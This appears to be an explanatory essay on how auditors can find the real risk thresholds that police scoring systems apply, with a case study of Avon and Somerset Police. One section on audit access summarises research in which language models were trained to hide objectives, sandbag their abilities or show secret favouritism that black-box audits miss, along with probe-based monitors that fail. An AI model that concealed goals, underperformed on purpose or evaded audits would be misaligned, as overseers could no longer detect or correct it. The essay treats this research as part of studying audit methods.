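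*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes white-box access to a model's internals from "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and deployment details. Outside-the-box access is often more useful for finding a threshold.

The inspector should then run the agency's March files through the supplied copy. If the copy reproduces all 100,000 stored scores, it is almost certainly equivalent to the model the agency used in March. If the scores match but the recommendations don't, the settings or the calling code must differ from the live system's.

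### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the easiest kind of learned model to inspect. It adds up weighted facts and converts the sum z into a probability p:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Since p rises whenever z does, a cutoff of t on the probability is also a cutoff on the sum:

p ≥ t exactly when z ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)).

Suppose an agency uses

z = −2 + 0.9 × (weapons arrests) + 0.6 × (times shot) − 0.04 × (age)

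and acts when the probability is at least 25%. Then z must be at least ln(1/3), or about −1.10, which means that the three weighted facts must add up to at least 0.90. For someone with two weapons arrests who has never been shot, they add up to 0.92 at age 22 and 0.88 at age 23. The agency would therefore act on this person until the 23rd birthday. With a cutoff of 20%, the facts would need to add up to only 0.61, and the agency would act until the 30th birthday.

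The agency could get the same result by keeping the stated cutoff at 25% and raising the constant from −2 to about −1.71. In that case an inspector could see the change in the parameters, but only by comparing the old and new versions. If the old probabilities were calibrated, the new ones would be too high, so someone with a true risk of 20% would now get 25%.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) presents COMPAS's score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum too, with inputs such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders can't do this calculation for it. Such a complicated tool may be unnecessary. According to *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), later research found COMPAS no more accurate or fair than a linear model with only two inputs, whose cutoff an inspector could draw as a straight line on a graph.

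### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a file and assigns a value at the end. A tree ensemble adds up the values from many trees. The score can change only where the result of some test changes, so an inspector can list every place where a step could occur. A model with 100 trees, each with three levels of tests, contains at most 700 tests, so the score can't have more than 700 steps as one person's age varies.

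A small example has a starting value of 30 and three trees:

- The first adds 20 points for a weapons arrest.
- The second adds 15 points for being under 25.
- The third adds 12 points for someone under 21 with a weapons arrest.

A person with a weapons arrest scores 77 at age 20, 65 from 21 to 24, and 50 from 25 onwards. With a cutoff of 70, the agency acts on this person until their 21st birthday. It would do the same with any other cutoff from 66 to 77, but with a cutoff of 80 it would never act on this person.

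The complete list of possible scores is much harder to produce. A model of 100 trees with eight end points each has 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of end points, although most are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. The inspector would instead list the steps for particular kinds of people, or use software to search for the largest step.

A large step doesn't prove that anybody planted a threshold, because trees produce steps everywhere. If the inspector has the training data and code, retraining the model will help show whether the step comes from the data or from a later edit.

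### Neural networks

A neural network passes the file through layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The score is then a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that change from one region of possible inputs to the next.

Such a network can't make a true jump, but it can come close. Let x be a raw score and s the final score:

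s = x + 10 × max(0, x − 69) − 10 × max(0, x − 70).

Up to 69, the final score equals the raw score. Between 69 and 70 it rises by 11 points, and from 70 up it is ten points above the raw score. For whole-number raw scores, this is the same as a rule that adds ten points to any score of 70 or higher.

An auditor who tried raw scores of 60, 65, 70 and 75 would get 60, 65, 80 and 85, and would know only that the extra points are added somewhere between 65 and 70. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes ExactLine, a method that uses the network's parameters to find exactly where. It follows a straight line between two inputs through the network. Weighted sums keep the line straight, but a unit that replaces negative values with zero bends it wherever the unit's value crosses zero, and the method splits the line at that point. In the example, it would find bends at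 69 and 70. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) extends the method from a line to a flat slice, so an inspector could vary age and arrests together.

A model with 40 inputs has too many lines and slices to trace them all, but formal verification can cover a whole region at once. The inspector states a claim, such as "nobody without an arrest in the past ten years scores 70 or more", and a solver either proves it for every possible file or produces a file that violates it. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) shows how to translate a network into logical statements. Each unit's weighted sum is either above or below zero, which gives a linear inequality, and together the inequalities define a region with its own formula for the output.

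A proof of this kind could rule out a secret exception that thousands of random queries might miss. But 50 units have 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible patterns of positive and negative values. Many of those can't occur, but a solver still can't always finish the proof for a large network. The proof also covers only the components the inspector includes, so a proof about the network won't reveal an exception in the calling code.

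### Probes and altered activations

For larger networks, inspectors often study activations, the values that the network's units take while it processes a particular input. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those values to tell, for instance, whether a file mentions a gang. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a readable form, but the network may not use it to compute the score.

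A probe's failure can also be informative. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could recover a fact from a model's activations, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't respond to that fact than any number of test queries. But it is hard to show that no classifier could, because a different probe might succeed where the first failed.

To learn what the network uses, the inspector has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) does this with models that answer questions about text and images. It pushes the activations towards refusal at strengths rising in steps from 0 to 1. Refusals begin at about 0.4 for unsafe requests and about 0.6 for safe ones.

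How strongly an inspector must alter a network's activations to flip its output depends on the input, and that strength isn't the cutoff. An inspector of a model that scores threats should record the score at each flip. If the recommendation always changes as the score passes 70, whichever activations the inspector alters, that is good evidence of a cutoff at 70. If the network produces only a score and other software compares it with the cutoff, the inspector won't find a flip inside the network.

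Large alterations can also break the model. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) reports that pushing a language model strongly towards "threat" produced repetitive, incoherent text about threats, whatever the original situation was. A decision that flipped at that strength would be weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

### The Entanglement Wall

A probe has its own threshold, which can fail on new cases even when the probe ranks them fairly well. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this on five language models. He averaged each model's activations over 100 harmful requests and over 100 harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. He then set the threshold to flag about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

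He applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to 450 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair covered the same topic in similar terms, but only one was for harmful help. For example, one might be for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it while responding to an attack. The table gives the results for his main set of 70 pairs.

| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | AUC on broad test | AUC on pairs | Error after refitting threshold |
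|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 99.8% | 70.1% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 99.6% | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 99.9% | 81.2% | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 99.7% | 81.8% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 99.9% | 86.0% | 22.9% |

The same thresholds had wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of a standard set of 250 harmless requests. The probes still scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But harmless requests from one pair often outscored harmful requests from another, so no single threshold could separate harmful from harmless requests well. The last column shows the average of the two error rates when Schwarz chose a new threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on the rest; random guessing would give 50%.

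Three other kinds of probe, trained on the same broad data, made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. For three of the models, training probes on matched pairs instead reduced the average error to between 4% and 11%. So the activations did contain the distinction, but the probes had not learned it from the broad training data. Classifiers that used only the words of the requests also did very well on the broad test but barely better than chance on the pairs.

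Schwarz worked alone, and no second person checked his labels, although an automated check matched 94% of them. Only three of the five models met all the criteria he had set in advance for an "Entanglement Wall". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports results consistent with his. When its probes were applied to a new style of writing, they still ranked moral text above neutral text in more than 90% of pairs, but their thresholds no longer worked.

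Neither study scored people, but an auditor who trained a probe on obvious cases, such as convicted killers and people with no record, could expect similar trouble near an agency's cutoff, where files look much alike. An agency that used a probe as its threat score would have the same problem with its own threshold.

### Why feature attribution misses the cutoff

Agencies and vendors may offer a chart that shows how much each fact contributed to a person's score. SHAP, a popular way to make one, considers every order in which the facts could enter the model and averages how much each fact changes the score when it enters. (With many facts, it uses a sample of the orders.)

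Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show why this doesn't explain a decision. In a version of their example adapted to threat scores, A is a weapons arrest, B is a gang entry and C is an address in a certain district. Each is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise, and

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC.

A person with the address, the arrest and the gang entry scores 22. The address raises the score by 20 points if it is added last, 10 if it is added second and 0 if it is added first, so its average contribution is 10. The arrest and the gang entry contribute an average of 6 each.

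If the agency acts at a score of 1 or higher, the address doesn't change the decision about this person, because the score would be 2 without it. But if the cutoff is 12, removing any one of the three facts prevents the action. The SHAP values are 10, 6 and 6 in both cases, because the calculation doesn't use the cutoff.

An auditor can apply SHAP to the recommendation instead of the score. With the cutoff at 1, the arrest and the gang entry then get 0.5 each and the address gets zero, which is an improvement. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a rule requiring both the arrest and the gang entry would produce the same values, whereas in the example either one is enough.

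They recommend counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest sets of facts whose removal would change the decision. In the example with a cutoff of 1, the only such set contains both the arrest and the gang entry. If the rule required both facts, removing either one would change the decision.

Counterfactual explanations, like test queries that add one fact at a time, can help bracket a cutoff. But the inspector has to choose what removing a fact means. Replacing a person's age with zero makes no sense, and replacing it with the average age may give a different answer from replacing it with the age of similar people.

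### When a language model does the rating

A language model can read a person's file and give an opinion on how dangerous they are. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks that language models could do in England and Wales, and 17 risks of using them. In *AgenticSimLaw*, researchers had several language-model agents debate in a simulated juvenile court before predicting whether a young offender would be rearrested within three years.

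Language models' results so far are not impressive. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite a comparison in which language models generally did worse than traditional models and human predictions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that, in a sentencing study, a language model's predictions added nothing to what the ordinary records explained. That was a hard test, since the records themselves predicted little. Newer models may do better.

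The threshold in such a system may be written in the instructions, for example "recommend a visit if the risk is 80 or more", and an inspector who examined only the parameters would not see it. The agency may instead ask the model only for the word "high" or "low". The model gives each word a probability, and the software can either pick the more likely word, which puts the cutoff at 50%, or draw one at random according to those probabilities. With a random draw, a person whose file gives "high" a probability of 30% would get that rating in about three runs out of ten. The inspector therefore needs the instructions, the setting for random choice and the exact version of the model.

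Analysts also use language models to write the code for ordinary risk models. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 language models would account for a common problem in the training data. If past visits prevented violence, the people who benefited look safe in the records, and a model trained on those records will underestimate the risk for people like them. Without a hint, none of the six older language models wrote code that corrected for this in a child-welfare example, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their answers. In 57% of answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but didn't properly fix it in the code. An inspector who read only the documentation could easily conclude that the code corrects the problem when it doesn't.

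### How much does access help?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, in which auditors can only submit inputs and see outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They point out that test queries are limited and that auditors can't examine the parts of a system separately. Separate examination matters for thresholds because the same change in recommendations could come from the score, the band table or a setting.

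*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, and notes that this carries fewer risks than stronger access. That position is compatible with the case for stronger access, and auditors should use both kinds when they can. To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the parameters, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

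There is some experimental evidence on how access affects audits, all of it from language models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is weak evidence because it comes from four teams and one model, and it can't separate the value of the parameters from that of the data.

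Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 56 models and an automated investigator. The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58% using the best black-box tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Sometimes the investigator had good evidence from inside the model and failed to draw the right conclusion, so a more capable one might have benefited more from the same tools.

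Human auditors have struggled too. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified one model correctly with access to the activations, and two after it was allowed to retrain the models. Its probes correctly flagged one model but also raised false alarms, and the team found them hard to calibrate.

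Black-box methods also have clear failures. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that standard black-box techniques detected a model's hidden favouritism only when the auditors knew whom it favoured, and even then only sometimes. Auditors would face a similar problem with a scoring system that secretly exempted a few people.

These exercises make white-box tools look less useful than Casper and colleagues hoped, but the auditors in them, unlike someone auditing a threshold, didn't know what they were looking for. The software has to compare the score with the threshold before it makes a recommendation, and a programmer with the source code and settings can usually find that comparison without interpreting the model. It is harder to establish what the threshold was on a given date in the past.

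## Records that show which threshold was applied

An agency's current code and settings show only its current threshold. To find the threshold it used last March, an auditor needs the model, settings and scored files from that month, along with records of what officers did. If the agency kept all of these, the work is mostly routine record-checking, whether the system uses machine learning, a points scale or handwritten rules.

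### The audit, step by step

Suppose the invented agency, which says it acts at 80, opens a year of records to an auditor.

1. Collect every version of the model, the input processing, the band table and the threshold setting, with the times at which each came into force and the name of whoever approved it. Put them on one timeline. At any moment there should be exactly one version of each part in force, or one per district if districts differ. A gap means that someone has lost a version or left it out.
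2. Draw a random sample of actions, preferably from a record that the scoring unit doesn't keep, such as a custody register.
3. Recompute each person's score from the inputs stored at the time, using the model version then in force.
4. Apply the threshold in force at that moment, along with any rule about past scores, and compare the result with what the agency did.
5. Ask the agency to explain every mismatch, with evidence from the time of the decision.

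An auditor cannot recompute a past score if the agency keeps only its current files. Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025), a reply to a records request, lists the 91 inputs of a model that scores people's risk of violent offending. Each input counts one type of offence linked to the person over one period, such as robberies between three and six months ago. The counts change as time passes, and they can also change if police record an offence late or reclassify it. An auditor who recomputed a March score from the October files could therefore get a different number even if everyone had followed the rules.

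Four sampled actions at the invented agency might look like this:

| Score on file | Recomputed score | Threshold on record | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 84 | 80 | Nothing to explain |
| 73 | 73 | 80 | An override signed that morning, citing an informant |
| 81 | 76 | 80 | The system counted one arrest twice |
| 74 | 74 | 80 | No override on file |

The person with an 81 on file was harmed by a wrong score, but the agency applied its stated threshold. The unexplained 74 suggests a hidden threshold, though a single case could be a clerical lapse. If the agency really acts at 70, about 85% of its actions are against people in the 70s, so a sample of 20 actions would typically contain 17 such actions.

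Staff could cover this up by filing an override for every one of those people, so the auditor should count the overrides at each score as well as read the reasons given for them. If staff file overrides for all 929 people in the 70s and for almost nobody in the 60s, they are using a cutoff of 70, even if the forms give other reasons.

### What a decision log needs

An agency can make this audit possible by writing a log entry for each decision at the time it makes it.

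| Field | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood at the time | Whether the score follows from the file |
| Score | Whether anyone changed it later |
| Model version | Which code to use for recomputing the score |
| Threshold version | Which cutoff the software applied |
| Recommendation | Whether the software applied that cutoff correctly |
| Override, with reason | Whether staff departed from the recommendation, and why |
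| Action | What the agency did to the person |
| Officer | Whom to ask, and whether some officers have a cutoff of their own |

Each field also needs a timestamp, because a reason an officer entered after a complaint is much weaker evidence than one entered before the visit. The threshold field should hold the threshold value itself or a version number that cannot be reused. If it only refers to "the current setting", the auditor will find whatever is in the settings file on the day of the audit.

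The log has to include people the agency took no action against, because a list of actions can't show whether anyone who scored 80 or above was passed over. For the invented agency, this means 1.2 million entries a year, which is not a lot for a modern database.

Even with all eight fields, an auditor may not know how much the score influenced the decision. West Midlands PCC (2023), an internal evaluation of a scoring tool at another English force, found that some offender managers used the score as their starting point, while others used it to check decisions they had based on other tools. The log would look the same in both cases if the decision matched the recommendation. Timestamps showing when the officer first opened the score and when they entered a decision would help, although an officer can make up their mind before typing anything.

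Some instructions about which threshold to use will not be recorded in the log. Solicitors Journal's *High Court upholds Met Police WhatsApp deletion policy* reports that the court found it lawful for London's police to have officers set WhatsApp conversations to delete automatically after 90 days. If a supervisor used such a conversation to tell a team to act at a threshold of 70, the message could be gone before an auditor arrived.

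### Checking in both directions

Suppose the agency's log for March contains 160 actions, all correctly recorded and all against people who scored 80 or more. Officers also visited 929 people who scored in the 70s, but the log contains none of those visits. The auditor could recompute every score in the log without finding an error or learning of the missing visits.

The audit therefore has to run both ways:

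- From log to action, the auditor picks log entries, including ones that record no action, and looks for the same people in dispatch records, custody registers and officers' notebooks. This can reveal a visit to someone whom the log lists as left alone, or a detention that the log lists as a visit.
- From action to log, the auditor starts with those other records and looks for a matching log entry. This can reveal actions that nobody logged at all.

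In the example, about 85% of the visits in a complete dispatch record would have no matching action in the log, so checking ten visits from that record would almost certainly expose the problem.

The agency may answer that the other 929 visits were ordinary police work unrelated to the score. The auditor can test this by checking whether the rate of visits jumps at a score of 70.

Dispatch records can have gaps too. If 40 residents can prove that officers visited them, and 30 of those visits are in the dispatch records, the records contain perhaps three-quarters of all visits. The estimate is rough because people who come forward may have had unusual visits, and an officer who keeps a visit out of one record has a reason to keep it out of the other.

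*Predictive policing*, a campaign page by the British human rights organisation Liberty, calls for every police AI system to produce a "clear, traceable record of how decisions were reached". That would be a big improvement on current practice. But such a record covers only what staff do through the system, so auditors would still need a separate list of actions.

### How many records to check

The formula for random test queries also gives the number of records to check. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, an auditor who checks 299 random records and finds no unexplained deviation from the stated threshold can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all records contain one.

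The figure of 299 applies to a very large set of records. The invented agency takes only 1,089 actions a month, so 259 clean records would be enough for a single month. To allow one deviation in the sample and still reach the same conclusion, the auditor needs a sample of 473. The auditor should choose between these rules before sampling, because drawing more records after each bad one until the result looks acceptable weakens the guarantee.

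A sample of actions would include many of the 929 people who scored in the 70s, but a sample of everyone in the March log could miss them. If the auditor drew 299 people at random from all 100,000 in the log, the sample would contain about three of the 929 on average, and none about 6% of the time. A finding that "fewer than 1% deviate" would also allow for almost 1,000 people, enough to include all 929.

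The guarantee also applies to the sampled period as a whole, not to each part of it. A threshold in force for one weekend may account for very few of a year's actions, so the auditor should draw a separate sample for each version on the timeline. If the 299 records all come from the agency's own log, the result applies only to logged decisions.

### Avon and Somerset: counting the models

The public record of the Avon and Somerset force, which covers Bristol in south-west England, falls far short of this standard. The fullest account is *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by Wilding and Burgess for Liberty Investigates and WIRED. They counted at least 23 models, including ones to predict who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or become a victim of domestic abuse. The force designed its Offender Management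 App to hold data on around 300,000 people.

Avon and Somerset Police itself gives other numbers. Its web page *Data science* reports 40 to 50 models since 2013, mainly decision trees and regression models. Its *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), another reply to a records request, lists nine in use in June 2025. Six of those score people, and three search for crimes that staff have filed as non-crimes. All these counts could be correct, since they cover different periods and may treat new versions differently. But an auditor would need a complete list with dates to build a timeline.

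Evidence of approval is patchy. In March 2016 the force's ethics committee advised caution and said the public must be told how the force was using such methods. According to Wilding and Burgess, the committee does not appear to have discussed predictive analytics after 2017. The force states on its website that a separate data science ethics group reviews every product. A spokesperson told WIRED that the group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues, but the force probably could not have known that without the group's review.

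Data protection review worked in one case. According to Avon and Somerset Police's *DPIAs Qlik App* (2024), the force's data protection officer had concerns about a proposed "Potential Offenders Dashboard" and didn't sign off its impact assessment, and the force never put the dashboard in place. The Offender Management App does have a signed assessment. The Early Intervention App, which uses the model with 91 inputs, had no completed assessment of its own when someone asked in April 2025. The force said it had restricted access to a minimal number of users.

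### The Social Finance review of 2023

Two of the models scored children for their risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. Insight Bristol, a joint team of the police and Bristol City Council, built them on a shared database. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that social workers used the models to decide which children to help first and police used them to identify potential predators.

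In 2023 Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the database and the team's data work for Bristol and Somerset councils. The review found the database useful to child protection staff, but called the risk models the "weakest element" of the project. The reviewers wanted to test the models, but the source code and variables could not be found, so nobody could recompute any child's score.

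The review also described a new version of the scores, based on police records alone. The police had stopped using the council's data because they wanted to score children across five council areas and couldn't get the other councils to share theirs. Staff then noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. If anyone kept an old cutoff after the switch, it would have picked out different children.

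One staff member told the reviewers about methodically checking "the 30 names", then largely giving up because it took so long. That sounds like a quota rule, though the list may not always have had 30 names. When this person largely stopped checking, the effective threshold for those cases changed, and probably no system recorded the change.

The Bristol Cable (2026) learned from a records request that the council shut both models down in May 2023 after concluding that they were "not fit for operational use". Neither the council nor the police seem to have kept a record of the reasons. Gary Davies, who had led Insight Bristol, says that staff never relied on the scores. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who studies the project, believes that the models seriously affected some young people. A decision log could have helped to settle this disagreement. Bristol City Council's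 web page about the team, *Insight Bristol*, lists only benefits in its summary of the Social Finance evaluation.

### The Eticas review of 2026

The second review, by the AI auditing firm Eticas, covered the police's wider set of models and used different evidence. The force gave WIRED more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models that it dated to between 2017 and 2024, and WIRED passed them to Eticas with some background documents. The scores measured how well the models predicted, but Eticas had no log of what officers did.

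Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision, meaning that a high proportion of their flags were wrong. For more than three years, the burglary model's precision was below 10%, so fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged as high risk went on to offend. Some models' results also shifted sharply, which Eticas considered untypical of well-governed models in operational use.

The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that its automated audit process had kept using a static file that nobody deleted after the decision not to deploy. That is plausible, since an automated job can easily run for years after everyone has forgotten it. An auditor could confirm the force's account with a dated deployment record or a log showing whether any officer ever opened a burglary score, but not with the performance scores. The force also said that a police expert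 on the subject reviews each model before deployment, and that it updates models or turns them off when it finds problems.

To show that it checks for bias, the force supplied a screenshot of an app that compares the average scores of white people and people of colour, with "no significant difference" between them. Eticas objected that this doesn't test whether a model's outcomes are discriminatory. Averages are an especially poor guide to the effects of a cutoff. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of another group score 20 and the other half score 80, both groups average 50. A cutoff of 70 would flag nobody in the first group and half of the second.

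### What the performance figures leave open

The force's June 2025 disclosure gives "Offender", a model that predicts reoffending, an accuracy of 99.25%, a precision of 75.5% and a recall (the share of actual reoffenders the model flagged) of 33.9%. Readers can use these figures to work out how many people the model flagged in the test.

Let π be the share of people in the test who reoffended. The model missed 66.1% of them, so its misses come to 0.661π. It correctly flagged 0.339π, and since 24.5% of its flags were wrong, its false flags come to 0.339π × 0.245 / 0.755, or 0.110π. All errors together are 0.771π, and the accuracy figure puts them at 0.75% of people. So π is about 1%, and the model flagged about 0.44% of people. (A model that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 99.0%.)

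The disclosure also gives a Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and outcomes on a scale from −1 to 1. The force reports 0.71, but the other three figures imply about 0.50, so the four can't all describe the same test. Outsiders can't use the underlying counts to find the mistake, because the force says it doesn't record true and false positives.

Even correct precision and recall figures wouldn't reveal the threshold at which officers act. Both depend on the cutoff chosen for the test, and the disclosure neither gives that cutoff nor shows that officers use it. The invented agency could truthfully publish its precision of 37.5% and recall of 60%, measured at a cutoff of 80, while its officers used a cutoff of 70.

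The model would flag about 1,300 of the 300,000 people the app was meant to cover, if they were like the people in the "Offender" test. The force may act on far fewer. Police Professional's *Visual analytics transforms efficiency* reports the force's claim that the software was invaluable in dealing with its "top 30 highest risk offenders", and a senior officer has spoken of a "league table" of dangerous criminals. Those phrases suggest that officers work by rank, as under a quota rule. But a promotional article in Bdaily (2017) describes an app that profiles offenders by "level of risk", which sounds more like bands. The force says that an officer always makes the final decision, so there may be no fixed cutoff. To tell which of these is true, an auditor would need the scores of both the people officers acted on and the people they left alone.

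### John Pegram's request

John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, was convicted of assault for striking an officer in the face, apparently by accident, at a 2017 protest. He first heard about the Offender Management App in 2023 and asked the police in early 2024 how they were using his data. They refused to tell him. Months later, after he had hired solicitors, they confirmed that he was on the app but wouldn't elaborate.

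In 2025 the force told Pegram that he had a profile but no risk score, because it hadn't linked him to any offence in the past two years. This fits the inputs to its violence model, none of which covers more than the previous 24 months. But the answer doesn't cover earlier years. Bdaily's article described an offender management app as already in use in January 2017, so Pegram may well have had a score between his arrest and 2019. He still doesn't know whether he had one or whether anyone acted on it.

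In July 2025 his lawyers told the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge. Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, supports the challenge. The same month, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, found in *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (2025) that the force had broken freedom of information law by failing to answer parts of another person's request about its "Reoffender" model.

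The force told WIRED in 2026 that it was "identifying an independent party" to review its models. By early October, no findings from that review seem to have appeared, and no ruling on Pegram's challenge had been reported. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall* advertised a public meeting on 1 October about the force's models.

Bristol Copwatch, a local group, offers residents a template letter, based on one by Liberty, for requesting their data from the app. Residents can use it to ask for their risk score, the data behind it, the names of the bodies that received it and the logic of any automated decision. Anyone trying to find a threshold should also ask for every past score with its date, the risk band or cutoff in force on each date, and a list of the actions the police took.

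## Proving which threshold was used without publishing it

Agencies that refuse to disclose a cutoff often argue that people who knew it would stay just under it. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold investigative guidelines if disclosure could help people get around the law. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to choose which to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) reports that judges have accepted the agency's argument that taxpayers could otherwise lower their scores to avoid an audit.

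### Who could stay under the line

Cofone and Strandburg call this behaviour gaming, and think operators exaggerate the danger. Disclosure does harm only if several conditions hold together:

- The score is a loose measure of what the agency cares about.
- The person can change the facts that go into it.
- The change costs the person less than it is worth.
- The change lowers the score without making the person any less dangerous.

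Many inputs to threat scores fail one of these tests. Nobody can change their age or undo an old arrest. A person who leaves a gang or finds a job to get a lower score has probably also become less dangerous, which is what the agency wanted.

The argument for secrecy is stronger when the score depends on habits that are easy to change. If police flag people who buy plane tickets with cash on the day of travel, a drug smuggler can book two weeks ahead with a card, unless late booking was important to the business. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, an early draft of a follow-up article by Cofone and Strandburg, gives the example of a house where only members of one drug gang meet. Visits to the house are an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and meets somewhere else.

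Knowing the cutoff is usually less useful than knowing the inputs, because the cutoff alone doesn't show a person what to change. Someone who knows that the score counts phone calls to gang members can stop making them, whatever the cutoff is. The cutoff becomes useful to people who also know their own score and what changes it. If the agency acts at 70, a person at 74 knows that losing five points would put them below the cutoff, and a person at 55 knows that they have 14 points to spare. Applicants know their own scores in the draft's example of a law school that announces a minimum admission test score, but people with threat scores often can't find out whether they have one.

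Harmless people could also use a published cutoff to avoid being flagged. Of the 1,089 people the invented agency acts on, 999 are harmless. If publishing the cutoff let one in ten of those 1,089 get below it, about 100 harmless people and nine real threats would avoid a visit. Publication might still do more harm than good if the visits prevent bombings, and real threats may try harder than anyone else to lower their scores. But the agency should have to show this with evidence, particularly since an agency that claims a cutoff of 80 and acts at 70 has another reason to keep the number secret.

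Even when secrecy is justified, it needn't extend to everyone. Police who want a warrant can hide their evidence from the suspect, but they must show it to a judge.

### Sealing the threshold

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, accept that some rules for tax audits and airport screening may need to stay partly secret. They propose that agencies use cryptography to prove that they apply such rules consistently. The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope on public display. (The digest in an oblivious audit is a commitment to a table of answers.) For a threshold, it could work like this:

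1. The agency writes a short file, such as "threshold 70, version 12, in force from 1 March".
2. It generates a long random number, called the opening key.
3. It puts the file and the key through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, typically of 32 bytes. This string is the commitment.
4. It publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette, and keeps the file and the key.
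5. If a court later orders the agency to hand over the file and the key, anyone who has them can repeat step 3 and check that the result matches.

If the agency changes 70 to 80 in the file, the hash function gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file and key that produce the same string. The key also stops outsiders from guessing the threshold. Without it, anyone could hash the file with each of the 101 possible whole-number thresholds and see which one matched.

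The agency makes a separate commitment to its model, including the input processing, so that it can change the threshold without resealing everything else.

Kroll and colleagues point out that an agency could undermine a commitment by sealing a meaningless file or destroying the key. A court could then assume whatever was least favorable to the agency, but it still wouldn't know what the threshold had been. An agency could also seal two files, one with a threshold of 70 and one with 80, and later open whichever suited it. Preventing this requires a single public register with exactly one threshold commitment in force at any time. Even an honest commitment to 70 doesn't show that the agency used 70 in any particular case.

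### Proving that a secret score reached a secret threshold

To prove which threshold was used without revealing it, Kroll and colleagues add zero-knowledge proofs. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines these proofs by three properties. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). In practice, soundness usually means that cheating would take an infeasible amount of computing.

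Here the agency would prove that it knows a model, a threshold and a personal file that match three published commitments, and that the model gives the file a score at or above the threshold.

To prove it, the agency's software first turns the whole calculation into equations. The comparison at the end is the easiest part to follow. If s is the score and t is the threshold, the software has to find seven digits, each 0 or 1, such that

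s − t = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅ + 64b₆.

The equation b × (b − 1) = 0 forces each digit b to be 0 or 1. For a score of 73 and a threshold of 70, the difference is 3, so b₀ and b₁ are 1 and the rest are 0. For a score of 66, the difference is −4, and no set of zeros and ones adds up to a negative number. The equations therefore have a solution only if the score reaches the threshold.

The agency must then show that it has a solution without revealing it. Many proof systems encode the solution as polynomials that satisfy an identity only if every equation holds. The verifier checks the identity at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if d is a million and there are about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false proof has essentially no chance of passing. The agency also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that their values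 at the chosen point reveal nothing about the solution.

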